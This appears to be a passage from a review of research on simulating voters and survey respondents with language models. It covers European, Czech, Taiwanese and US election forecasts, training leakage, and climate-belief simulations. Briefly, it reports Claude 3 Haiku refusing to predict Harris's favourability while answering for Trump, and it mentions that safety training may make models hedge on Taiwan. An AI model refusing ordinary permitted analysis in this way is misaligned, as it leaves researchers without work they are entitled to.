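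Other errors came from relationships that GPT-3.5 missed or exaggerated. In the survey, people who identified with the Greens were especially unlikely to vote for the AfD, and AfD identifiers were especially unlikely to vote Green, but the simulated votes did not show this. People who wanted to limit immigration were less likely to vote Green in both the real and simulated data, but they were more likely to vote for the AfD only in the real data. GPT-3.5 also linked living in East Germany to voting for the Left or the AfD. This pattern is familiar, but it did not appear in the survey once the regression accounted for the other facts. In 16 answers, GPT-3.5 treated people aged 58 to 94 as too old to vote.

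For 78 people, the model failed at least once to name a vote, even after repeated prompting. Two-thirds of these people had no party.

### The 2024 European Parliament election

Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024), in *United in Diversity?*, applied the method to all 27 EU countries. They asked for the predictions before the European elections, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). The profiles described about 26,000 eligible voters from a Eurobarometer survey taken a year earlier, and included demographics, political interest, left-right position and attitudes to the EU, but not party identification. Each prompt listed the main competing parties and asked whether the person would vote, and for whom.

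In a talk on *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde (2025) reported that GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, while actual turnout averaged 49%. The model named the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its estimates of party vote shares were off by 7 to 15 points on average. Errors of that size are very large when ten parties divide the vote, because the average party then has only 10%. The errors were smaller for green and left-wing parties.

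Predictions were better in Western countries with widely spoken languages and worse in Eastern Europe, especially where people speak a Slavic language. A shortage of training text could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the countries, such as turnout. Turnout in European elections is low in much of Eastern Europe, so a model that predicts high turnout everywhere will be less accurate there.

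Prompting in the native language rather than English generally made turnout predictions worse, although in Poland they were equally poor in both languages. For party shares, English prompts worked better in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse in France and Poland. These results are also hard to explain simply by a shortage of local text, because native-language prompts should have helped if they gave the model better access to local knowledge.

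Of the other two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more, though its errors on party shares were smaller. Mistral 7B, a small French model, could not complete the task and often replied that it was difficult to say. Removing the political attitudes from the profiles made the predictions worse. Since the researchers compared totals with official results, the study doesn't show how many individual votes the models got right. It also doesn't show how much party identification would have helped.

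### Newer results from the Czech Republic and Taiwan

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. It simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with four OpenAI models. The researchers described 3,880 people from a national survey to the models in Czech, using ten facts about each person, including age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but not party or ideology. The best models' vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, roughly as close as the last polls before the election.

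They did not ask for a single choice. Each model gave the probability that a person voted and a probability for each party if they did. Multiplying the two gives the person's contribution to a party:

wᵢₚ = P(party p | person i voted) × P(person i voted)

Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing a party if they vote adds 0.4 votes to that party's total. Each party's vote share is its total divided by the total for all parties.

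However, the election took place at least two years before the models' training data ends. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the result, its average error was 0.5 points, much smaller than the simulations' error. The accurate vote shares are therefore weak evidence that the models can predict people's votes from their backgrounds.

Neruda and colleagues also checked which parties' probabilities rise and fall together across profiles. In GPT-4o's answers, the probabilities for SPOLU and PirSTAN, the two main opposition alliances, correlated at 0.76. The probability for ANO, the governing party, correlated at 0.65 with that for the far-right SPD (unrelated to the German party) and at −0.81 with that for PirSTAN. These patterns resemble how voters actually moved. A Czech panel study estimated that about 370,000 people switched from PirSTAN to SPOLU late in the campaign, while almost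 nobody moved between PirSTAN and ANO.

These correlations are better evidence than the vote shares, because memorising the national result wouldn't be enough to produce them. But Czech news coverage describes which kinds of people support which parties, and a model could reproduce the blocs from that coverage while getting most individual votes wrong. Neruda and colleagues did not report how many individual votes the model predicted correctly.

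In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could predict the political attitudes, though not the votes, of individuals in Taiwan. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people taken after the 2024 elections, in which three parties competed. They gave the model five background facts about each person, including party identification, and the person's answers to 28 questions. The model then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions.

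Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the best of three open models, was right 52.1% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, was right 58.3% of the time after training on about 960 people from the same survey. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Qwen3.5 made about 10% fewer errors and the random forest made about 22% fewer. The prompts included the percentage of the population giving each answer, so the models could have matched the baseline without using any information about the individual.

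| What the model had to predict | Options | Average of the three models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 5 | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Whether relations with China are getting better or worse | 3 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| How much the person likes the governing party | 11 | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Position between independence and unification with China | 11 | 23.3% | 56.1% |

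Ku and colleagues report accuracy ranging from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for sovereignty, and argue that attitudes tied to party are easier to predict. The number of answer options accounts for part of this range. Liking for the governing party is a strongly partisan attitude, yet the models were right only 29.5% of the time on its 11-point scale. The number of options doesn't explain the result for sovereignty, because the random forest did far better on the same scale. The profiles therefore held information about this central issue in Taiwanese politics that the language models failed to use. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may lead models to hedge on such a sensitive subject, but removing the tendency to refuse made one model more accurate on this question and another less accurate.

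A more recent model also had shortcomings outside the West. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans and asked about immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but individual answers varied too little, and opinions did not correlate with each other as they do among real Singaporeans.

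### Separating thin training data from weak party ties

The German study allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. GPT-3 matched 89% of American votes in 2020, and GPT-3.5 matched 46% of German ones, a difference of 43 points. The German regression matched only 62%, even though it was fitted to the real votes. About 27 of the 43 points therefore remain even with a method that doesn't depend on internet text. The likely reasons are looser party ties, the larger number of options, and the inclusion of non-voters, whom the American test left out.

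The remaining 16 points or so are attributable to the model itself. Thin training data could explain some of this, particularly for the AfD, where GPT-3.5 fell furthest behind the regression, and so could the random choice of words. The German evidence therefore suggests that weak party ties and the number of options matter more than a lack of text, though it comes from one election and an old model.

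The models may also contain some of the missing information without showing it in their answers. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models and elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They used parties' published positions to find components inside each model that make a particular party's name more or less likely to appear. They then measured how strongly each profile activated those components and converted the totals into party shares. These shares were often closer to real survey results than the models' output probabilities were, although the benefit varied by country, party and model. Where the method helps, the training data must have contained more useful information than the answers suggest.

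The most direct test would repeat the German comparison in many countries, with the same kinds of facts in every profile and a regression tested on people it had not been fitted to. The regression's score would show how well the profiles can predict votes in each country, and the gap between that score and the language model's would show how much the model is missing. If the model does worse because of thin training data, the gap should be wider in countries with less text in the local language. Weak ties between the profile facts and votes should instead lower both scores together. Britain, Canada and New Zealand would be especially useful because they have several parties and plentiful English text.

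A second test would give the model a description of each party's positions and supporters, along with recent polls. If its predictions improved a lot, that would suggest it had lacked local knowledge. Training a model on survey data from a country's voters, as researchers have done in Brazil, would make it harder to tell the explanations apart, because the data would supply both facts about the parties and information about how loosely people are attached to them.

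Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how country names in the prompt affect simulated answers to questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. When profiles gave only age, birth year and gender, simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a typical correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, while further personal details brought no consistent gain. Predictions for individuals were close to useless throughout. Wang also replaced each country's name with a wrong one to check whether the model was responding to that particular country.

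A version of this test for elections could replace the parties' names with neutral labels and describe only their positions. If accuracy hardly changed, the model was probably not relying on information about those parties in its training data. If accuracy fell sharply for German parties but not for American ones, that would count against the thin-data explanation, because it would mean that German political text had been helping the model considerably.

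## Predicting elections that had not yet been held

Most of the elections in the last two sections took place before the models' training data ended. A model that does well on them may be inferring how a certain kind of person would vote, or it may be using information in its training data about how such people did vote. Researchers call the second possibility training leakage.

### How a known result leaks into a prediction

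The most direct form of leakage is remembering the result, as GPT-4.1 did for the 2021 Czech election. But researchers who use profiles don't ask for the national result, so leakage usually works through what the model has read about particular groups. After an election, journalists and academics publish exit polls, county maps and long explanations of which voters changed sides. A model trained on this text can repeat their findings when it answers as a member of one of those groups. In the notation used earlier, a forecaster needs

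P(V | B, text written before the election)

but a model trained later supplies

P(V | B, text written before and after the election).

The two probabilities probably differ most for the voters who surprised everyone, and those are the voters a forecaster most needs to get right.

*Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) illustrates how hard leakage is to measure. The study had OpenAI's GPT-4o vote in the 2016 election as each of 6,571 participants in the American National Election Studies, then added up the votes by state. When the prompt described only the person, GPT-4o got eight states wrong. When the prompt also told it to consider the state's voting history, it got only Michigan and Florida wrong. A state's record before 2016 is a legitimate clue, but GPT-4o's training data also included the 2016 result, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from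 that.

Leakage doesn't guarantee a good score, either. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4o's predictions gave Hillary Clinton 343 electoral votes, when she won 227, and Joe Biden 406, when he won 306. Some of the error came from the sample, since the participants' own reported votes would have given Clinton 297 and Biden 333. But the model was further off than its sample, even though its training data covered both elections at length. Both good and bad scores on past elections are therefore hard to interpret.

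Researchers can also leak the last election's result into their method by trying several prompts and keeping the one that best reproduces it, even if the model has no information about that election.

One safeguard is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. This requires knowing the cutoff. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023 in one part of their paper and October 2024 in another. A model with the later cutoff could have been trained on polls from almost the entire 2024 election campaign.

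Forecasts are safer when researchers record them before the vote and don't change them afterwards, because neither the researchers nor the model can then use the result, whatever the model's training cutoff. The model may still have been trained on early polls of the same race, in which case its forecast isn't fully independent of polling.

A forecast is also better evidence if it is made public before the vote. In September, Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported that Aaru, a start-up that polls AI chatbots instead of people, had come within 371 votes of the result of a Democratic primary held in New York in June. A company can choose which forecasts to publicise once it knows how they turned out, so one success reported afterwards is weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts usually are.

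### Attitudes to a pandemic the model had never read about

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) uses GPT-3 to examine whether anyone could have predicted how liberals and conservatives would divide over COVID-19. The older model was useful because its training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic began.

Each prompt began with a speaker who was either a liberal and lifelong Democrat who had voted for Clinton, or a conservative and lifelong Republican who had voted for Trump. Both speakers thought the other party had been a disaster. The prompt then explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that an issue, such as whether masks should be mandatory, was controversial. It ended with words such as "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed. Kozlowski and colleagues covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each side,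 producing 179,000 answers.

The researchers scored the answers with a second model that represents phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for phrases that have similar meanings. An answer closer to "good idea" than to "bad idea" got a positive score. A prediction counted as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys taken during the pandemic.

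GPT-3 got the direction right in 84% of cases. Its simulated liberals were more willing to get vaccinated and wear masks, and more supportive of mandates and of closing businesses. Its clearest mistakes were about proof of vaccination, which it predicted conservatives would favor for air travel, bars and restaurants. Its answers on closing schools and stopping international travel were inconsistent, and they showed no partisan difference over whether masks work.

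The result is more impressive than it may look in hindsight, because in 2019 one could reasonably have argued that conservatives would be the ones demanding lockdowns. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination. Some liberals had long distrusted vaccines. When Kozlowski and colleagues had GPT-3 justify its answers, the two sides' justifications differed mainly in their appeals to freedom, safety, and trust in government and scientists, which were familiar partisan themes before the pandemic.

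However, the score measures only the direction of the partisan gap. A simulation in which 95% of liberals and 5% of conservatives support mask mandates would count as correct even if the real figures were 80% and 45%. The 49 issues also overlap a good deal, so they amount to fewer than 49 separate tests. For example, someone who opposes a mask mandate will usually favor ending one. And the prompts described extreme partisans, which makes a gap easier to find.

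### Forecasts from the 2024 presidential campaign

Jiang and colleagues also forecast the 2024 presidential election. By October 30, 2024, they had asked GPT-4o to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris as each of the same 6,571 people, and they posted the results online before the election. The forecast was 318 electoral votes for Trump, who won 312.

The predicted total was close because errors in individual states cancelled out. GPT-4o got six states wrong, the same number as if it had predicted that every state would vote as it had in 2020. It did predict the national winner correctly, whereas repeating the 2020 results would have given the wrong winner. But the same model, with the same profiles, had overestimated the Democrats' 2020 total by 100 electoral votes, so there was little reason beforehand to trust this forecast.

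In a second forecast, Jiang and colleagues combined the simulated votes with each state's past results:

forecast share = 0.8 × past share + 0.2 × simulated share

They had chosen 0.8 because it worked well for 2020. This version gave Trump 309 electoral votes and missed only Nevada and New Hampshire. Most of this accuracy came from the past results. Averaging each state's 2016 and 2020 margins, without a language model, would have missed only Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania.

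The same approach was less accurate where voters shifted more. In a version of the paper dated eleven days before Germany's 2025 election, Jiang and colleagues correctly predicted the order of the six main parties, but they predicted 4.5% for the Left party, which won 8.8%.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied a simpler use of language models during the same campaign. They used a dataset in which several models were asked almost daily, without profiles, to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable opinion of Harris or of Trump. They compared the answers with five ordinary polls from the campaign.

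All nine models and settings that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated the share of favorable views of her. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, between 5 and 10 points, and went in both directions. Internet access didn't consistently improve accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku refused to make a prediction about Harris but made one about Trump.

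GPT-4o therefore greatly overstated Harris's popularity when asked about the whole electorate, but predicted that she would lose when prompted to simulate the votes of thousands of individuals. A model's lean depends on how researchers get an answer from it. The comparison is limited because people can dislike a candidate and still vote for them, and the five polls covered adults or registered voters more often than likely voters.

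### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

The most careful test so far is *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which the American survey company Verasight published on November 18, 2026. Verasight used a current model, froze its forecasts five weeks before Election Day, and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

The profiles came from a post-stratification frame, a table that estimates how many people have each combination of traits. Verasight's frame had 21 million combinations. The company adjusted it to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 profiles for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. For each profile, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that the person would vote for each candidate. Using these probabilities, instead of counting each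 person as a certain vote for the likelier candidate, avoids some of the exaggeration described earlier.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the difference between the two candidates' shares of the two-party vote, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share.

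Much of the synthetic forecasts' disadvantage came from their lean. The squared root-mean-square error is the sum of the squared average lean and the variance of the errors around it:

8.3² ≈ 5.7² + 6.0² and 6.4² ≈ 3.8² + 5.1²

Subtracting each method's lean would have left errors of about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. But nobody knew the leans in advance, and the polls had leaned the other way in recent elections.

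The difference in winners is only one race, which could easily be luck. The fourteen races also amount to fewer than fourteen independent tests, because the errors tended to go in the same direction. The polls were also not hard to beat. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that their average miss in 2026 was the fourth largest since 1998. Polls in the last three weeks underestimated Senate Democrats by 3.3 points on average, and by about 9 or 10 points in Georgia, Texas and North Carolina.

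Elections should also be an easy subject for this method. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* points out that pollsters have published thousands of results about Donald Trump for models to learn from.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. It advertises that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the 2026 House vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4. Morris wrote the analysis of the polls' errors, co-wrote the Senate test and publishes polls with Verasight. A company that sells simulations might have built a better simulation. But Verasight froze its forecasts in advance, used a strong model and compared the results with public polling averages rather than its own surveys. These choices left it less room to favor its product.

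The company scored both methods against the votes counted by November 5, two days after the election. Final counts will change the errors but are unlikely to reverse the ranking. If later votes moved every race 1 point toward the Democrats, the synthetic error would rise to about 9.0 points and the polling error to about 7.0. If they moved every race 1 point toward the Republicans, the errors would fall to about 7.6 and 5.9.

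Later results also confirm that Democrats did well in the closest contests. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) used counts from November 24 for the six Senate races the Cook Political Report had rated toss-ups. Democrats won all six, by 4 to 6 points in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Ohio, and by 12 points in Texas. Among five national pollsters, every error of more than 5 points in these races underestimated the Democrat. The best of them, the New York Times and Siena, missed the margins by an average of 2.1 points in their final polls, so an average of all polls is a lower standard than the best poll.

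Verasight also compared groups of simulated voters with the Voter Poll, a large survey of voters that CNN publishes. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. Verasight supplies data to the Voter Poll, so this benchmark isn't independent of the company either.

The errors were largest for young voters, pure independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose party and past vote are little help in predicting their choice. Text from 2024 could also have skewed the model's predictions for people who hadn't voted that year, since surveys then found them leaning slightly toward Trump. Morris reports that the 2024 nonvoters who turned out in 2026 voted for House Democrats by 71% to 25%.

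### The national House vote in 2026

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford, simulated the 2026 House election with much more detailed profiles. They based their design on psychological research into how people answer survey questions. They gave each simulated respondent an invented biography and memories of important events, and showed some respondents news. The model then went through several steps before answering whether the person would vote and for whom.

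The researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates. The regression estimates how each type of person in each place would vote, drawing on similar people and places when there are few answers. Post-stratification then weights those estimates by how many people of each type live in each place.

The simulation, from a single week of the campaign, gave Democrats an 18.7-point lead in the national House vote, 10 points larger than their 8.7-point lead in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the simulation's remaining problems.

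The simulation looks much more accurate when compared with the actual vote. In mid-November, Morris reported that Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points.

| | Democratic lead | Difference from about 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Jonaitis and colleagues' simulation | 18.7 | 4.7 too Democratic |
| Polling average during the campaign | 8.7 | 5.3 too Republican |
| Morris's final poll with Verasight | 12 | 2 too Republican |

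The simulation was about as accurate as the polling average, and a change of about a point in the final count could reverse which was closer. But this is only one number from one election. A method with a large, steady lean toward Democrats would have looked equally good in 2026 but done badly in 2024, when polls underestimated Republicans. The Senate test is stronger evidence because it covers fourteen contests.

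Jonaitis and colleagues also ran a simpler simulation that used only demographic profiles. Adding biographies, memories and news moved the estimate toward Democrats, which they say is the direction polls suggested. The simpler simulation must therefore have given Democrats a smaller lead than the polls did. Simulated respondents who saw news were more Democratic than those who did not, although the uncertainty was large.

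### Why the two forecasts erred in opposite directions

*AI polls are fake polls* argues that simulations should not be called polls, and its reasoning helps to explain these errors. Pollsters learn about a new election by asking people about it, but a simulation has no respondents, so any information about the public mood in 2026 has to come from the model's training data, the frame or the prompt. Verasight's frame drew heavily on the 2024 election. Jonaitis and colleagues put memories and current news into the prompt.

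Anchoring a forecast to 2024 is a problem if different people turn out. According to Morris, the people who voted in 2026 had preferred Harris to Trump by about 5 points in 2024, although Trump had won that election by 1.5. Morris also reports how each group voted for the House in 2026. Harris voters chose Democrats by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters chose Republicans by 91% to 7%. If one assumes that 10% of the 2026 electorate hadn't voted in 2024, and ignores third parties, these figures show how much turnout mattered:

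| Vote in 2024 | Democratic lead in 2026 | Share of voters, Harris ahead by 5 | Share of voters, Trump ahead by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 95 points | 47.5% | 44.25% |
| Trump | −84 points | 42.5% | 45.75% |
| Did not vote | 46 points | 10% | 10% |
| National result | | Democrats by 14.0 | Democrats by 8.2 |

The change in turnout alone moves the result by almost 6 points, regardless of the 10% assumption, so a forecast that predicted every individual correctly but gave 2024's Trump and Harris voters their old weights would have been too Republican by that amount. Verasight's lean was 5.7 points. The two figures may be close partly by coincidence, since one is for the national House vote and the other for 14 Senate races. But turnout is the most convincing explanation for much of the lean, and it fits Morris's finding that the polls that relied most on past voting to identify likely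 voters had the largest errors.

Pollsters could ask people whether they planned to vote. In Morris's polls, adults who said they would definitely vote had preferred Harris by 5.2 points, almost exactly the margin in the real electorate. GPT-6-sol had no comparable information about which Trump voters had lost interest in voting since 2024.

Weighting by reported 2024 vote also biased real polls. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, estimate that it made them about 2 points too Republican, or 1 point using Verasight's data alone. They found that many people who had voted for Trump no longer admitted it, so a sample weighted until its reported votes matched the official result had too many Trump voters. The profile assigns a simulated respondent's past vote, so this bias affects a simulation only if the frame's builders relied on people's reports of how they had voted.

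The House simulation probably had the opposite problem, giving current events too much influence. A midterm campaign produces a lot of bad news about the president's party. Many real voters barely follow it or have a firm party loyalty that it doesn't change. But a model has the news in its prompt and is likely to treat it as relevant. The larger Democratic lead among simulated respondents who saw news fits this explanation, but the difference was uncertain and the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of each addition.

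A general bias toward Democrats in language models could have contributed. Older models overstated Harris's popularity in 2024, and GPT-4o gave the Democrats far too many electoral votes when it simulated 2016 and 2020. But this bias can't be the main explanation for both forecasts, because Verasight's forecast leaned Republican, as did the demographic version of the House simulation. The difference between House and Senate elections is also an unlikely reason, since polls underestimated Democrats in both.

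Researchers can get fresh information without running a survey by using what real people write. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads social media accounts from the months before the 2020 election and records each owner's probable background and vote. The model therefore classifies evidence about actual people instead of inventing voters. If supporters of one party change their minds or lose interest, their posts may show it. However, people who post about candidates are not typical of the electorate, and those who have stopped paying attention to politics may not post about it.

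## Predicting what Americans believe about global warming

Researchers check simulations of climate beliefs against surveys, because election results can't show whether a simulation is right. Lee, Peng and colleagues (2023) did this for the American public in *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?*, the final version of which appeared in *PLOS Climate* in 2024. Their benchmark was the Yale and George Mason climate survey, which some of them help run.

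The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 profiles of respondents to the 2017 and 2021 surveys. One kind of profile contained only demographic facts, and the other added the three issue covariates described earlier (importance, discussion and awareness of the scientific consensus). The models answered questions about whether global warming is happening, what causes it and how worried the person was.

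Demographic facts alone were enough for the models to reproduce presidential votes but not climate beliefs. According to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, models given only these facts estimated that nearly everyone in the country believed global warming was happening, when about 73% of adults did. Adding the covariates brought the answers much closer to the survey, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The results followed the same pattern for beliefs about the causes of global warming and worry about it.

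The two models are from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date. The models' errors are still worth explaining because the causes may also affect newer models.

The survey's organisers have published their results since 2008, so both models had probably been trained on text reporting that around seven in ten Americans believe global warming is happening. A lack of information about public opinion is therefore unlikely to explain the models' errors. Their answers didn't reflect that information when they responded as one person at a time.

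### Why votes are easier to simulate than beliefs

Party predicts votes much better than it predicts climate beliefs. About 94% of partisans voted for their party's candidate in 2020. In the Pew survey, predicting that every Democrat blames human activity for warming and that no Republican does would be right for only 75% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

This explains why a model would get more individuals wrong on climate, but not why nearly all of them would say yes. They would nearly all say yes if the model gave the most likely answer for each profile. The numbers below are invented, but they add up to 73% of the public saying that global warming is happening.

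| Group | Share of the public | Say global warming is happening | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 95% | Yes |
| Independents | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| Moderate Republicans | 15% | 70% | Yes |
| Conservative Republicans | 25% | 42% | No |

In this example, 52.5% of all Republicans say yes. A model that uses only a person's party and always picks the most likely answer would therefore predict that everyone, including every Republican, says yes. Its overall estimate would be 100% instead of 73%. This method works well for votes because the two parties' majorities vote for opposite sides, so the errors from Republicans who vote for a Democrat and Democrats who vote for a Republican roughly cancel. On whether global warming is happening, the errors don't cancel because they all inflate the share who say yes.

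If the model also used ideology, it would predict that conservative Republicans say no, and its overall estimate would be 75%. That estimate would be almost right, even though the model would be wrong about the 42% of conservative Republicans who say yes. So this explanation works only if the models lacked a clear sign of which Republicans were conservative, or didn't use it enough. This weakness wouldn't have shown up when predicting votes, because moderate and conservative Republicans mostly vote the same way.

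One way to check the explanation is to ask for percentages instead of individual answers. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, they had the model answer 20 times as a single member of the group, and separately had it estimate once how the whole group would answer.

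Asking for percentages gave a more accurate average opinion than asking for answers as individual group members in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The individual answers were also far too alike, with a standard deviation that was on average 0.42 lower than that of real answers. The standard deviation of the estimated percentages was 0.04 too high. The questions covered many subjects besides climate, but the result shows that a model can estimate reasonably well how a group divides and still give nearly the same answer every time it answers as a member of that group.

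### Whether the models' own views leak into the answers

The question "Is global warming happening?" also differs from a question about votes because it has a correct answer. Developers train chatbots to answer factual questions accurately, and telling them to answer as somebody else may not fully override that training. If it doesn't, simulated respondents would accept climate science more often than the people they represent. Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, a hostile commentary on the study, quotes Lee and colleagues as writing that the models "seem to assume a universal belief in global warming".

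Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, measured how models answer climate questions when they aren't told to answer as a particular person. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, the questions from a United Nations survey of more than 73,000 people in 77 countries. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer rather than collecting written replies.

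The models' answers generally showed more concern about climate change than those of the average person in the survey, especially about future risks and long-term policy. They didn't closely match the answers from any country. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the median distance between a model's answers and the closest country's was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between similar countries.

Locatelli and colleagues then told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to answer as citizens of particular countries. This sometimes moved the models' answers closer to real citizens' answers and sometimes further away. A short persona therefore doesn't reliably replace a model's default views, which makes leakage a plausible explanation for the American result. But this evidence is only indirect, because nationality predicts a person's climate views much less well than party does among Americans.

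A language model can predict that almost everyone believes in global warming either because its own answer leaks into its predictions or because it tends to choose the most likely answer. The improvement from adding covariates is consistent with both explanations. If a profile says that global warming doesn't matter to someone, "no" becomes a more likely answer, and the profile also gives explicit evidence that the person's answer may differ from the model's own.

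A question on which most Republicans reject the scientific view, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming, would help distinguish between the two explanations. A model that always gives the likeliest answer for a Republican would put Republican agreement near 0%, while a model whose predictions are skewed toward its own default answers would put it above the 21% in the Pew survey. Comparing a base model with the chatbot made from it would also help, since developers reward accurate answers most directly in the second phase of training.

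### The people who don't know

About one in six adults doesn't know whether global warming is happening. But a model that predicts the most likely answer will almost never predict "don't know", because another answer is usually more common, even among people who pay little attention to the subject.

Splinter reports that the highest accuracy in the study by Lee and colleagues was 85% when the answers were yes and no, and 75% when "don't know" was also an option. If the first figure covers only people who gave a definite answer, missing the undecided would be enough to explain the fall. Suppose that 12% of people didn't know and the model never predicted it. Its accuracy would then be

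0.85 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.75.

These accuracy figures look much less impressive beside a rule that says yes for everyone. With 73% saying yes, 12% undecided and the remaining 15% saying no, the comparison is:

| Answers allowed | Highest accuracy | "Yes" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, counting only people with a definite view | 85% | 83% |
| Yes, no or don't know | 75% | 73% |

On these assumptions, the best simulation made only 12% fewer errors than the rule in the first case and 7% fewer in the second. The exact numbers depend on how Lee and colleagues treated the undecided, but most of the 85% clearly comes from the popularity of one answer.

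The covariates still improved the simulation, though these accuracy figures barely reflect it. Predicting "yes" for everyone would overstate the share of yes answers by 27 points and miss every doubter. With three possible answers, its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.28. A simulation that produces about the right number of doubters is more useful to a pollster, even if it often misidentifies who they are.

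The same problem affects the overall range of results. According to the abstract of the paper, which the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication announced in August 2024, GPT-4's accuracy with covariates ranged from 53% to 91%, depending on the question. The 53% could be a better performance than the 91% if people's answers to that question were spread more evenly.

### Whether the covariates give the answer away

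A person who says global warming is extremely important to them almost certainly thinks it is happening. Awareness that scientists agree it is happening is a slightly weaker predictor of that belief, because some people know what scientists think and disagree. How often someone discusses global warming is probably the weakest predictor of the three, since committed doubters may also discuss it often.

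These clues affect the topline as well as individual answers. In any silicon sample built on a real survey, the survey determines how many people have each profile, and the model supplies only their answers. When the covariates nearly determine the answer, most of the information in the topline comes from the survey. A simulation could follow a real change in public opinion between 2017 and 2021 because the covariates changed, even if the model had no information about those years.

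Evidence from Verasight suggests that extra information helps only when it is closely related to the question. In tests on other subjects, the company added people's turnout records and their views on Donald Trump's tariffs to the profiles, had the model reason step by step, and switched to GPT-5. These changes did not reliably improve the predictions and often made them worse. Someone's view on tariffs mostly reflects their politics, which the model could already infer, whereas how important they consider global warming is very closely related to the belief being predicted.

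Whether this counts as prediction depends on what a pollster wants to do. A pollster who has to run a climate survey to collect the covariates could add the question about belief at little cost. But an existing survey may have asked how important people found global warming without asking about a policy that became controversial later. Filling in those missing answers would count as prediction, and the pollster could check it by asking a few hundred people the new question.

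Models also tend to rely too heavily on the attitudes in a person's profile. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had models predict whether survey respondents would believe and share false claims. The profiles described each person's demographics, attitudes, habits and the people they talk to. One of the three surveys asked 377 Americans to judge three misleading climate memes.

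All these facts together explained between 4% and 23% of the variation in real people's answers. They predicted the simulated answers much better. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and behaviour and made little use of the information about people's social contacts. If models weighted the covariates Lee and colleagues used in the same way, they would too often predict that people who care little about global warming deny it.

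A chart published by the George Mason center fits that expectation. In both years, GPT-4 with covariates produced a larger share of "no" answers than the survey did. The covariates removed the excess of believers but seem to have overcorrected somewhat.

### The underestimate for Black Americans

Even GPT-4 with covariates, the most accurate combination, underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. The earlier version of the paper reported that the models also underestimated how worried Black Americans are about it. Splinter quotes Lee and colleagues as attributing such biases to training data in which some groups are underrepresented.

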